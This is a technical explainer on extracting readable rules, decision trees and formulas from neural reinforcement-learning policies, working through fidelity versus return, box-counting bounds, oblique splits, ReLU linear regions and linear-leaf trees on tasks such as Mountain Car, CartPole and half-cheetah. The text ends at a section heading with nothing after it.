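# Extracting readable rules from robot and navigation policies: the obstacles posed by continuous, high-dimensional and random environments

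## What rule extraction is and how it works in simple settings

Rule extraction turns a controller that people cannot read into one they can, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a formula or a short program. The original controller is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it learned its task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning has produced strong controllers for robots and self-driving cars, but a network's weights do not show people how it reaches its decisions. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists insurers, police, developers and passengers among the people who would benefit from seeing how a self-driving car makes decisions.

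The usual mathematical description of the task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (what the controller can observe at one moment), a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), a number that follows every action. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Its return is the total reward collected in a run:

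G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, though benchmark scores are usually undiscounted sums of rewards. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. Some algorithms adjust the network's weights so that actions that preceded high returns become more likely. Others, such as DQN (deep Q-network), train the network to estimate each action's return, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Either way, the trained network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and no single step looks like a reason for choosing an action.

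### What a readable policy looks like

Mountain Car is the standard small example. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state is two numbers, position and velocity, and the three actions are to accelerate left, accelerate right, or do neither. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the flag, so the return is minus the number of steps. A policy solves the task if its return averages −110 or better over 100 runs.

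Mountain Car can be solved with one rule, which is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this rule optimal, with a random action when the velocity is zero, but a trained network has done slightly better. In *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues wrote the rule by hand, adding a test on position for the first step, when the car stands still. The handwritten rule had an average return of −106, compared with −101 for their DQN network, which reached the flag about five steps sooner. The rule fits in a sentence, whereas the conventionally trained controller in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) is an array of 151,941 numbers.

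Readable policies come in several forms, including decision trees and rule lists. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state and ends in a leaf, which gives the action. A rule list is read from top to bottom, and the first rule whose condition holds gives the action. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues extracted a ten-rule list from a network that plays a Mario game (*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*). One rule moves Mario right if there is a brick at a certain spot and a red coin directly ahead. The last rule makes him jump in every remaining case.

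Some policies can be written as a single short formula. In CartPole, a pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up, earning 1 point per step for at most 200 steps. The state is the cart's position x and velocity v and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. Engelhardt and colleagues found a single test that earns the full 200 points: push left if 2.788x − 1.843v + 41.16θ + 1.870ω < −0.008, and otherwise push right. A test on a weighted sum of features is called an oblique split, while a test that compares one feature with a threshold, such as v < 0, is called an axis-aligned split. Engelhardt and colleagues concede that their oblique rule, though compact, is hard to interpret. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) also describes a way to find formulas, by breeding and selecting candidate expressions,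 and its benchmarks include Mountain Car.

Programs can express more because they can refer to objects. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) writes extracted policies in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. A single rule amounts to "move in whatever direction leads to the key" and covers all four directions.

### The extraction loop

Nearly all extraction methods build on the same procedure. The experimenter first trains a network, called the teacher, in the ordinary way, then runs it on the task a number of times and records the state and the teacher's action at every step. This turns a control problem into a supervised learning problem, in which the experimenter fits a readable model, called the surrogate, to predict the teacher's action from the state. Finally, the experimenter runs the surrogate on the task and compares its return with the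 teacher's.

Engelhardt and colleagues ran this loop with CART, a tree-fitting algorithm from 1984 that repeatedly looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the recorded actions. As a check, they first used their handwritten Mountain Car rule as the teacher, and CART recovered it almost exactly. Threshold splits can't express "velocity equals zero", so the tree bracketed zero between −0.000003 and 0.000006. With neural teachers and trees only three questions deep, the returns were as follows.

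| Task | Actions | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 3 choices | −101.1 | −105.3 |
| Mountain Car, continuous version | any force from −1 to 1 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| CartPole | 2 choices | 200 | 200 |
| Pendulum (swing a pole up and hold it) | any torque from −2 to 2 | −154.2 | −1,241.2 |

The loop needs only the teacher's behaviour, so it works with any training algorithm, or with a human expert. In the CartPole case, the experimenters read the extracted tree and noticed that it amounted to two rules. When the pole is turning slowly, the policy pushes toward the side it leans to, and when the pole is turning fast, the policy pushes to slow the turning. Written out by hand, this policy scored 499 of 500 points on a longer version of the task, where their earlier handwritten rules had scored 488.

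Larger studies follow the same pattern with more data. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits each tree to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 runs and tests it on another 20,000. Some methods, such as DAgger and VIPER, also run the surrogate during fitting and label the states it reaches with the actions the teacher would have taken.

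### Fidelity, return and size

Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate's actions match the teacher's on the same states. When there is a finite list of actions, it is the share of test states on which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of test states where surrogate(s) = teacher(s)) / (number of test states)

When actions are continuous, the surrogate's action rarely matches the teacher's exactly, so *ORCAID* (2026), a rule-extraction method for continuous actions, uses the mean squared difference between the two instead. Return measures how well the surrogate performs the task when it is in control, and *ORCAID* reports it as a ratio to the teacher's return. Model size is the number of leaves, nodes, rules or coefficients. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as a proxy for readability, which a count can only approximate.

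Trees that perform well often differ greatly in size. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the extraction algorithm VIPER, which needed 3 nodes for a perfect score on CartPole, 31 on a toy version of the game Pong and 769 on Atari Pong with seven input features. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, its tree earned a return of 4,014, close to the teacher's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read from end to end.

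Rules with high fidelity can earn poor returns, and lowering fidelity doesn't always lower the return. Engelhardt and colleagues extracted a tree for Mountain Car in which one leaf prescribed "no acceleration", because the network sometimes did that. Changing the leaf to "left" makes the tree a poorer copy, yet the return stayed at about −105. Coppens and colleagues selected their ten Mario rules for accuracy. Jumping is most often the best button to press, so the rules made Mario jump a great deal, but a player who only jumps never finishes the level. The rules earned poor returns until the experimenters collected the states where rules and network disagreed and added more specific rules for them.

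Bastani and colleagues prove that the two measures, agreement with the teacher and reward, can rank policies in opposite order. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side exit near the left end leads to a reward of T, where T is also the number of steps in a run. The right end holds a slightly smaller reward, T − α, with α between 0 and 1. The teacher goes left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in only one step out of T, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees in all but one step and earns nearly the maximum.

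Garrido-Merchán's analysis shows where the discrepancy comes from. For a teacher and a surrogate that each pick one definite action per state, an identity from 2002 gives the return that the surrogate loses:

lost return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) · A(s)

The sum runs over the states where the teacher and the surrogate disagree. Here d(s) is the (discounted) share of time that the teacher spends in state s, and A(s) is the extra return that the surrogate would get by taking the teacher's action there once and then returning to its own policy. Fidelity on the teacher's own states weights each disagreement by d(s) alone and leaves out A(s), which may be huge, zero or negative.

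A surrogate can outperform its teacher. In a key-and-door puzzle, Garrido-Merchán edited the extracted program and kept only the edits that raised its return. The edited program beat a teacher with a capped training budget in all fifteen repetitions. *ORCAID* uses the same effect to test the teacher, since a surrogate that outscores its teacher has exposed a weakness in it. Which measure matters more therefore depends on what the rules are for.

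### Extracting rules or learning them directly

A designer can also make the policy a small tree or a formula from the outset and adjust it with reinforcement learning. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, call this the direct route, and they call training a network and then copying it into a readable policy the indirect route.

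The reasons for extracting a tree from a trained network, instead of training the tree directly, are mostly practical. Networks are easy to train because small changes in their weights produce small changes in behaviour. Trees lack this property because a threshold test switches abruptly from one answer to the other, and a change near the root can alter which inputs reach every branch below it. Bastani and colleagues tried a method that retrains a tree at every step of reinforcement learning. After 200,000 practice runs on CartPole, it reached a return of only 104, compared with 200 for their extracted three-node tree. Coppens and colleagues add that restricting the learner in advance can prevent it from finding any good policy, so they prefer to let the network become as complicated as it needs to be and simplify afterwards.

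However, Paleja and colleagues repeat an objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that a surrogate only approximates the network, so an explanation based on it may be false of the network. For example, Bastani and colleagues mathematically checked their 31-node tree for toy Pong and found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that situation, and they had no way of knowing whether it failed in others.

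Extraction can also reduce performance. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, call the drop after conversion "information loss" and avoid it by training the tree itself. Their method, SYMPOL, keeps the yes-or-no tests when the tree acts and treats them as smooth only when computing how to improve the tree. The trees average about 50 nodes. Paleja and colleagues train trees with simple linear formulas in the leaves. They report that these trees match their baselines or beat them by up to 33% in driving scenarios, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, also optimise a complete tree directly, but they claim only that their method is competitive with imitation. Direct training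 can now work, but it hasn't made extraction obsolete.

Rudin's objection is strongest when the network stays in control and the rules only describe it. With 95% fidelity, one decision in twenty gets a wrong explanation, and a reader can't tell which one. If the rules replace the network, the objection mostly no longer applies, because the rules are then the policy, and the remaining question is whether they perform well enough.

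### Why small tasks are easy

Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door puzzle has only 16,944 reachable states, few enough to query the teacher in each one and calculate the surrogate's return exactly, without sampling. Its features have descriptive names, such as whether the agent is carrying the key, and features like these can greatly help rules transfer to larger grids. On a related puzzle, nine rules from an 8 × 8 grid, phrased in terms of keys, doors and directions, achieved a return of 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid, while the return of trees that tested raw cell coordinates dropped to zero. There are only a few possible actions, so a rule's conclusion is a single word. Mountain Car is also deterministic after its random starting position, so the same push in the same state always has the same effect.

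Losing even one of these advantages can make extraction fail. Pendulum has only three input numbers and no randomness after the start, but its torque can take any value, and the three-level tree failed completely. Engelhardt and colleagues leave the cause open but suspect the teacher's many overlapping levels of torque, since the continuous version of Mountain Car, where the teacher used mainly two levels of force, caused no trouble.

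Robots lack all four advantages. Their joint angles, speeds and distances vary continuously, so their states can't be listed one by one. Cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) provide pixels and distances instead of named objects. The outputs are continuous values such as torques and steering angles. Wheel slip, sensor noise and the movements of people nearby mean that the same command can have different results each time.

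## Continuous states and the number of rules

Nobody can list all of a robot's states, so each rule has to cover a region of the state space and prescribe one action, or one formula, for every state in it. The number of rules depends mostly on how quickly the teacher's action changes across the state space and on whether the tests in the rules fit the shapes of the regions.

### Counting boxes

A rule that tests one feature at a time covers a box. For example, "position between 0.2 and 0.3 and speed between 0.5 and 0.6" is a box in two dimensions. To count the boxes, suppose that the designer has scaled each of the d features to run from 0 to 1, that each box prescribes one constant action, and that the teacher's action π(s) changes at a limited rate:

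|π(s) − π(s′)| ≤ L × (the largest difference between s and s′ in any one feature)

With L = 1, the action changes by at most 0.1 between two states if no feature differs by more than 0.1. Now take a box with sides of length h and prescribe the teacher's action at its centre. No state in the box is further than h/2 from the centre in any feature, so the error is at most Lh/2. If the designer accepts an error of ε, the sides can be h = 2ε/L long. Then L/2ε boxes fit along each edge of the cube, and filling the whole cube takes

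(L/2ε)^d boxes.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, each feature has ten intervals. Mountain Car has two features, which give 100 boxes. The spacecraft-landing task LunarLander has eight, which give 10^8, and the running robot half-cheetah has 17, which give 10^17. A dataset of 100,000 recorded states could cover at most one in a trillion of the half-cheetah boxes.

This is a worst case, but some policies would need that many boxes. One example is a policy whose actions alternate like a checkerboard between just above 0.05 and just below −0.05 on a grid of points. The grid has ten points along each feature, spaced slightly more than 0.1 apart. The actions at neighbouring points differ by more than 0.1, so no constant is within 0.05 of both. Any box that contains two grid points also contains two neighbours, so every point needs its own box.

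Many useful controllers depend on only a few of their features. If only three of the 17 matter, 1,000 boxes are enough. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, extracted a one-test rule for CartPole and could ignore the cart's velocity without losing any return. In LunarLander, the two features that record whether the legs touch the ground also made almost no difference, because the outcome is usually settled by the time the legs touch down.

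Controllers also visit only a small part of the state space. A good Pendulum teacher swings the pole up quickly and then keeps it nearly upright for the rest of the run. If a running robot repeated its gait exactly, its states would form a closed loop. A stretch of the loop along which no feature changes by more than 0.1 fits in one box, so a loop made of 200 such stretches needs 200 boxes, whatever the number of features. Real gaits vary from stride to stride, so they need more boxes. Still, VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, which nearly matched its teacher, had 9,757 nodes, far fewer than 10^17. Extraction methods rely on controllers visiting so few states. *ORCAID*, for example, collects its data near the states the teacher visits because sampling the whole space scales poorly with dimension.

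### Slanted boundaries

If there are only a few possible actions, the rules only have to trace the boundaries between states where the policy takes different actions, rather than follow a gradually changing number. The difficulty then comes from the direction of those boundaries.

Take a unit square with features x and y, and suppose the teacher pushes left above the diagonal y = x and right below it. Axis-aligned splits can only approximate the diagonal by a staircase. With k equal steps, each step crosses the diagonal at its midpoint and leaves two small triangles on the wrong side, each with two sides of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²). The k steps together misclassify

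k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

of the square. An error of 1% therefore takes 25 steps. A tree can build them with 24 tests on x to find the right column and one test on y in each column, 49 tests in all. A single oblique split, x − y < 0, has no error.

The staircase needs more steps as the boundary depends on more features. If the boundary slants through d features, the steps become columns over a grid with d − 1 dimensions, so halving the error multiplies the number of columns by 2^(d−1). But good performance doesn't always require an accurate staircase. A slanted boundary solves CartPole, but the three-level axis-aligned tree also earned the full 200 points.

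### The exact rules inside a ReLU network

Many control networks are built from ReLU neurons (rectified linear units). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network like this already is a set of rules, as a very small one with two neurons shows:

action = max(0, x + v) − max(0, x − v)

Each neuron is either on or off, which leaves four cases:

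- If x + v > 0 and x − v > 0, the action is 2v.
- If x + v > 0 and x − v ≤ 0, the action is x + v.
- If x + v ≤ 0 and x − v > 0, the action is v − x.
- Otherwise, the action is 0.

These rules reproduce the network exactly, and the same procedure works for any ReLU network. Once we know which neurons are active, the remaining multiplications and additions reduce to one linear formula. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) writes this formula as π(s) = W_r s + b_r for every state s in region r. W_r is the product of the network's weight matrices, with the columns of the inactive neurons set to zero.

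So an exact rule set always exists, but it can be enormous. Each neuron in the first layer divides the state space with one flat boundary. By a standard result in geometry, n such boundaries cut a d-dimensional space into at most 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d) pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The table compares this limit for a single layer of 64 neurons with the box count above.

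| Features | Boxes (L = 1, ε = 0.05) | Linear regions, 64 neurons in one layer (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2,081 |
| 8 | 10^8 | 5.1 × 10^9 |
| 17 | 10^17 | 2.1 × 10^15 |

These limits apply to the entire space, but Cohan and colleagues measured how many regions a policy actually passes through. They trained networks with 32 to 192 neurons on half-cheetah and three other simulated robots, and counted every region boundary that the state crossed during a run. The number of crossings per unit of distance was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, depended only slightly on the number of layers, and rose by only about 50% during training. Paths produced by random actions crossed boundaries about as densely as those of the trained policy. This is evidence against a possibility the experimenters had considered, that training packs more regions into the states the policy visits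 often to allow finer control there.

This suggests that much of the rule set from an exact conversion would describe states the robot never reaches. Another experiment by Cohan and colleagues is more encouraging for approximate extraction. They trained new networks of the same design to imitate finished half-cheetah policies, tuning the training so that the copies earned similar returns. The copies crossed significantly fewer regions than the originals. The researchers suspect that the originals' learning history or their different starting weights explain the gap. In either case, some of the original policies' complexity probably has little to do with the task, and a surrogate can leave it out.

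Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, exactly converted networks that choose from a list of actions into decision trees. Their algorithm builds the tree from the top down. At each node, it finds a neuron that could still be either on or off for the states that reach the node, and splits on that neuron's weighted sum. When no such neuron remains, it compares the actions' scores until one action is certain to have the highest, then makes a leaf. It never creates branches that no state can reach. They prove that the worst-case size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the network's widest layer, whereas it grew exponentially in earlier exact methods.

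A tree of this kind is still not readable, because a path from root to leaf may need a test for every neuron, and each test is a weighted sum. For 64 neurons and 17 features, one rule could contain 64 × 18 = 1,152 numbers. Chang and colleagues don't intend people to read the tree; they keep the network in control and use the tree to speed up mathematical checks of the network's behaviour, by up to 21 times on Mountain Car and 2 times on CartPole.

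### Finding good oblique splits

A small oblique tree, fitted to the teacher's recorded actions, falls between the staircase and the exact conversion. Such trees can be very compact, but good ones are hard to find. For an axis-aligned split, the fitting algorithm can try every option. With 30,000 recorded states and eight features, there are at most about 240,000 different splits, one for each gap between neighbouring values of each feature. An oblique split can tilt in any direction, and there are roughly 10^31 ways to divide the same states with a flat boundary. Threshold tests also can't be tuned gradually as network weights can. *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) describes the usual alternatives as computationally demanding optimisation without gradients or an extensive search over a grid of possible weights.

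In practice, algorithms start from random splits and improve them locally, so the result depends on the starting splits. Engelhardt and colleagues found that their oblique trees varied so much between runs that they built ten each time and kept the one with the highest return. *ORCAID* also draws random boundaries through recorded states, then refines the best one if it isn't accurate enough.

Results on Mountain Car show how much the search for splits matters. In their earlier rule-extraction work, Engelhardt and colleagues used their handwritten rule as the teacher. Axis-aligned trees matched it with three levels, but oblique trees needed at least six, which they considered too many to interpret easily. An axis-aligned split is an oblique split in which all weights but one are zero, so a perfect search would have needed no more than three levels with oblique splits. With better training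 data, the group later found an oblique tree that solves the task with a single test.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search by allowing only one kind of slanted test. Its method, INTERPRETER, computes the difference between every pair of features and adds these differences to the data as extra features. The standard CART algorithm can then try every split. The test x − y < 0 from the staircase example becomes an ordinary threshold on one extra feature, although a boundary such as y = 2x would still need steps. However, the Atari game Seaquest has 172 features and therefore 14,706 pairs, and the program ran out of memory on the games with the most features. To fix this, Kohler and colleagues dropped features that never change during play, which left 54 in Seaquest.

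### Results on control tasks

Engelhardt and colleagues tested oblique trees on seven control tasks. They fitted the trees to 20,000 states from the teacher's runs. They then repeatedly ran the best tree so far, labelled 1,000 of the states it reached with the teacher's actions, and refitted the trees with these states added to the data. The table gives the smallest number of levels at which a tree reached the passing score, averaged over ten repetitions. Acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing its tip upward, and in CartPole swing-up the pole starts hanging down.

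| Task | Features | Levels, axis-aligned | Levels, oblique | Numbers in the network | Numbers in the oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 | 1 | 136,710 | 9 |
| CartPole | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9,155 | 7 |
| CartPole swing-up | 5 | more than 10 | 7 | 534,534 | 890 |
| LunarLander | 8 | more than 10 | 2 | 9,797 | 31 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 3 | 1 | 134,656 | 5 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 2 | 1 | 1 | 732,406 | 5 |
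| Pendulum | 3 | 7 | 5 | 734,806 | 156 |

The contrast is most striking on LunarLander, where no axis-aligned tree with ten levels, and so up to 1,024 leaves, reached the passing score, but an oblique tree with three tests and four leaves did. Pendulum, on which three-level trees had failed in the earlier work, also became solvable, but it took five levels. The other columns call for some caution. Engelhardt and colleagues warn that a tree listed as failing may have missed the passing score by a tiny margin. The networks had default sizes, probably much larger than necessary, and the DQN counts include a second copy of the network that is used only in training.

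Oblique splits weren't enough on their own. When the experimenters used only states from the teacher's runs, oblique trees with up to ten levels failed on LunarLander too. They also drew states at random from a box around the region the teacher visits. With these states, trees with two levels worked on LunarLander and trees with five levels worked on Mountain Car, but the approach failed on Acrobot. In Mountain Car, the teacher's map of actions has odd patches in corners that its runs never reach, and random sampling made the trees reproduce them.

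Adding rules can make a tree worse. On the continuous version of Mountain Car, the tree with one test outscored the teacher, and as trees got deeper, their scores slowly fell back to the teacher's level. The experimenters think the small tree did better because it couldn't reproduce the teacher's mistakes, as larger trees can.

INTERPRETER was tested on larger tasks. Its trees outperformed their neural teachers with as few as 16 nodes on classic control tasks and on three Atari games, including Pong. VIPER's axis-aligned tree for Pong had 769 nodes, though it used a different teacher and different features. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched or beat the teacher on six of eight Atari games. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the Atari tests with only axis-aligned splits, no tree came close to the teacher.

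In tests on simulated robots, INTERPRETER matched the teacher on half-cheetah and on Swimmer, a snake-like robot, but failed on the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Half-cheetah and Walker2d have the same number of features, so the size of the state space can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the run ends when Hopper or Walker2d falls over, while half-cheetah can keep collecting reward after a clumsy step.

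Results on the Atari game Tennis suggest that tree-fitting algorithms can also miss a good first split. CART is greedy: it picks the split that looks best at each step without considering later ones. Trees with up to 64 nodes couldn't match the Tennis teacher, whose strategy depends on which side of the net the player is on. A policy with a hand-written first test for the player's side, followed by a separately extracted 32-node tree for each side, beat the single 64-node tree.

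### Reading a weighted sum

Oblique splits reduce the number of rules by making each rule harder to understand. The one-test tree for CartPole makes its choice by checking whether

4.904x − 0.1829v + 19.15θ + 1.520ω ≤ −0.0003.

Engelhardt and colleagues concede that adding up a position, a speed, an angle and a rate of turning "has no direct physical interpretation". Dividing by the largest weight helps a little, because the test then becomes roughly θ + 0.08ω + 0.26x − 0.01v ≤ 0, or "the pole leans left" with small corrections. Dividing the oblique CartPole rule from the group's earlier work in the same way gives θ + 0.05ω + 0.07x − 0.04v < 0. Both rules earn perfect returns, yet their weights for the cart's position and velocity differ by a factor of about four, so the exact weights are not facts about balancing a pole.

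The size of a weight doesn't reliably indicate a feature's importance either, because it depends on the units. The experimenters therefore varied each weight between −100% and 200% of its value and measured the return. In CartPole, the angle had the largest weight and also mattered most, but in many other tests the feature with the largest weight wasn't the most important.

When a test uses few features, some algebra can recover its meaning. The single test for Mountain Car, 0.3072x − 34.55v ≤ −0.1461, is equivalent to "push right if v ≥ 0.0089x + 0.0042, and otherwise left". Near the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.5, the threshold is almost zero, so this is the familiar rule of pushing in the direction of motion. The test also covers the first step, when the car stands still, by pushing right if the car is to the left of −0.476. The handwritten policy needed a separate test for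 that. In Pendulum, the first test of a three-level tree steers the pole toward roughly the speed at which it would come to rest just as it reached the top. Finding this took a physical calculation, which explains only one of the tree's seven tests.

Kohler and colleagues argue that their restricted tests don't make trees harder to interpret, because the difference between two features is often a familiar quantity. This is convincing for Atari games, where the player's position minus the ball's position is a distance, and the player's position minus its previous position is a speed. They also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, and INTERPRETER came first. But the study didn't include an axis-aligned tree, so it can't show how much the slanted tests affect readability.

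Differences between features are much less natural when the features have different units. Kohler and colleagues also extracted a tree from a human expert's fertiliser schedule for maize, and it reproduced all of the expert's actions. One of the tree's tests subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen and checks whether the result is below −17.5. The expert's rule is to apply 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80.

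## Continuous actions and what a rule outputs

When only a few actions are possible, a rule only has to name one. When the action is a torque or a steering angle, the rule also has to specify an amount, and a good teacher policy adjusts this amount gradually as the state changes. Better tests on the state can't solve this, because they only determine which rule applies. The rule's output can be a fixed number, a formula, or a blend of several formulas.

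### Fixed outputs

An ordinary regression tree has one fixed action in each leaf, usually the average of the teacher's actions there. Suppose a teacher balances a pole on a cart by pushing toward the side the pole leans to, with a force of 10 times the lean angle in radians, so the force fades to zero as the pole nears upright. A tree with leaves 0.02 radians wide might output 0.1 for angles between 0 and 0.02 and −0.1 for angles between −0.02 and 0. Its force is never zero and jumps from one value to the other as the pole passes through upright, which keeps the pole swinging. Shifting the leaves so that one covers −0.01 to 0.01 and outputs zero doesn't stop the swinging, because an unsupported pole soon tips out of this range and gets a sudden push at the edge.

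Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, observed this on a simulated inverted pendulum, where the force can take any value from −3 to 3. They fitted a seven-level tree to a neural teacher. To make fitting easier, they added a feature that combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity. They also added noise to the teacher's actions during recording so the data would include recoveries from near-failures. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, as the teacher did. But the teacher's force varied smoothly, while the tree's force kept switching direction at high frequency. This chattering wears out the mechanism on a real machine, but it did not lower the return, because the task gives one point for each step the pole stays up.

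The study is small, and one of its numbers can't be right. Al-Tamari and Kadour report that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but a run stops early if the angle exceeds 0.2095 radians, and all 50 runs lasted their full length. We would still expect the chattering, because the outputs are fixed.

For a robot with several motors, each leaf can store one number per motor, but a tree with 1,024 leaves can produce at most 1,024 combinations of torques. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks, but earned much lower returns on half-cheetah and Walker2D. The paper suggests that the limit on leaves was probably the cause. On Mountain Car, the trees never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

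### Choosing from a grid of actions

Some extraction methods need a finite list of actions. VIPER, for example, weights mistakes by how much return they cost, which requires the teacher's estimate of the return for every action. A designer can provide such a list by restricting each motor to a few values, but the values multiply across motors. With m values for each of k motors, there are m^k joint actions:

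- Half-cheetah has 6 motors, so 5 values each give 5^6 = 15,625 joint actions.
- A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 12, so 5 values each give 5^12 = 244,140,625.

Five values per motor is also a coarse grid. If torques run from −1 to 1 and the five values are evenly spaced, including both endpoints, rounding can change a torque by up to 0.25. Keeping the rounding error within 0.05 takes 21 values per motor, or about 86 million joint actions for half-cheetah.

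A dataset of 100,000 recorded actions can't contain an example of most of these combinations, though a teacher probably uses only a small fraction of them, just as it visits only a small part of the state space. The designer could extract a separate tree for each motor, which reduces the problem to 12 choices among 5 values. But each tree would divide the state space in its own way, and a reader would have to combine all 12 to see how the legs move together. The chattering would also remain, since the motors would still jump between fixed values.

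### A formula in each leaf

The main remedy is to replace the fixed number in each leaf with a linear formula, such as

torque = 2 × angle + 0.3 × angular velocity − 0.1.

Engineers have long used formulas like this, such as the standard proportional-derivative controller, which computes its command from the current error and the error's rate of change. The tree determines which formula applies, and the action changes smoothly within each leaf.

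Linear formulas can also greatly reduce the number of rules. In the earlier box count, where L limits how quickly the teacher's action changes, a fixed action in a box of width h had an error of at most Lh/2, so halving the width halves the error. Now suppose that the teacher is also smooth, meaning that its action bends away from a straight line at a limited rate M. If a linear formula matches the teacher's action and slope at the centre of a box, then at any other state in the box

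error ≤ (M/2) × (the largest difference from the centre in any one feature)².

No state is further than h/2 from the centre in any feature, so the error is at most Mh²/8, and halving the width cuts this to a quarter. To stay within an error of ε, the sides can be √(8ε/M) long, and filling the space takes about

(M/8ε)^(d/2) boxes instead of (L/2ε)^d.

The number of boxes therefore grows like ε^(−d/2) with linear formulas, instead of ε^(−d) with fixed outputs. With L = M = 1 and ε = 0.05, fixed outputs need ten intervals per feature and linear formulas need two (1.6, rounded up).

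| Features | Boxes with a fixed output | Boxes with a linear formula | Coefficients in the formulas, one motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 10^8 | 256 | 2,304 |
| 17 | 10^17 | 131,072 | 2,359,296 |

This is a large improvement, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of features, d. Each box's rule is also longer, because a linear formula has d + 1 coefficients for every motor. For half-cheetah, with 17 features and 6 motors, one rule can contain 108 output coefficients.

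The calculation assumes a smooth teacher, but a ReLU network has kinks where its linear regions meet. In a box that contains a kink, the error shrinks only in proportion to the box's width, as it does with fixed outputs. An oblique split along the kink removes the problem, because the network's output is exactly linear on each side, at least before any final function that keeps it within the motor's limits.

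Linear formulas don't help much if the teacher mostly switches between two levels of force, as on the continuous version of Mountain Car.

Formulas in the leaves also don't entirely remove jumps in the command, because two neighbouring formulas can disagree at the border. If both are within ε of the teacher's action there, the jump is at most 2ε.

### Interpretable Continuous Control Trees

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) use linear leaves in Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs). They train the tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, but the same kind of tree could also serve as a surrogate.

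The designer fixes the number of leaves in advance. Each test starts out as a soft oblique split, which computes a probability of going left:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))).

Here x is the list of features, w holds one weight per feature, b is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the probability changes near the threshold. Two operations turn this into an ordinary test. One sets every weight to zero except the one with the largest absolute value. The other replaces the probability with a definite answer, "left" if α(w·x − b) is above zero and "right" otherwise.

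For example, suppose two features have values 2 and 3 and weights 2 and 1, with b = 1 and α = 1. The first feature has the larger weight, so the test uses only that feature and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The soft version goes left with a probability of 0.95, and the hard version always goes left. A reader sees the test "is the first feature greater than 0.5?"

In the leaf, another set of learned weights ranks the features, and the leaf keeps the top e of them, a number that the designer chooses. For each motor, the output is

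action = sum over the e chosen features of (βⱼ × xⱼ + φⱼ),

where β holds the slopes and φ the constant terms. During training, the tree adds random variation to this value in order to explore. In use, it outputs the value itself.

Like SYMPOL, ICCTs act on the hard choices and treat them as soft only when the training algorithm computes its updates. People will therefore read the same tree that collects reward in training.

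An older approach trains a soft tree and hardens it only at the end. In a lane-keeping task, where the policy steers a car along a curving lane, hardening cut the return of a soft tree with linear leaves from 470 to about −39,800.

### Where linear leaves made a difference

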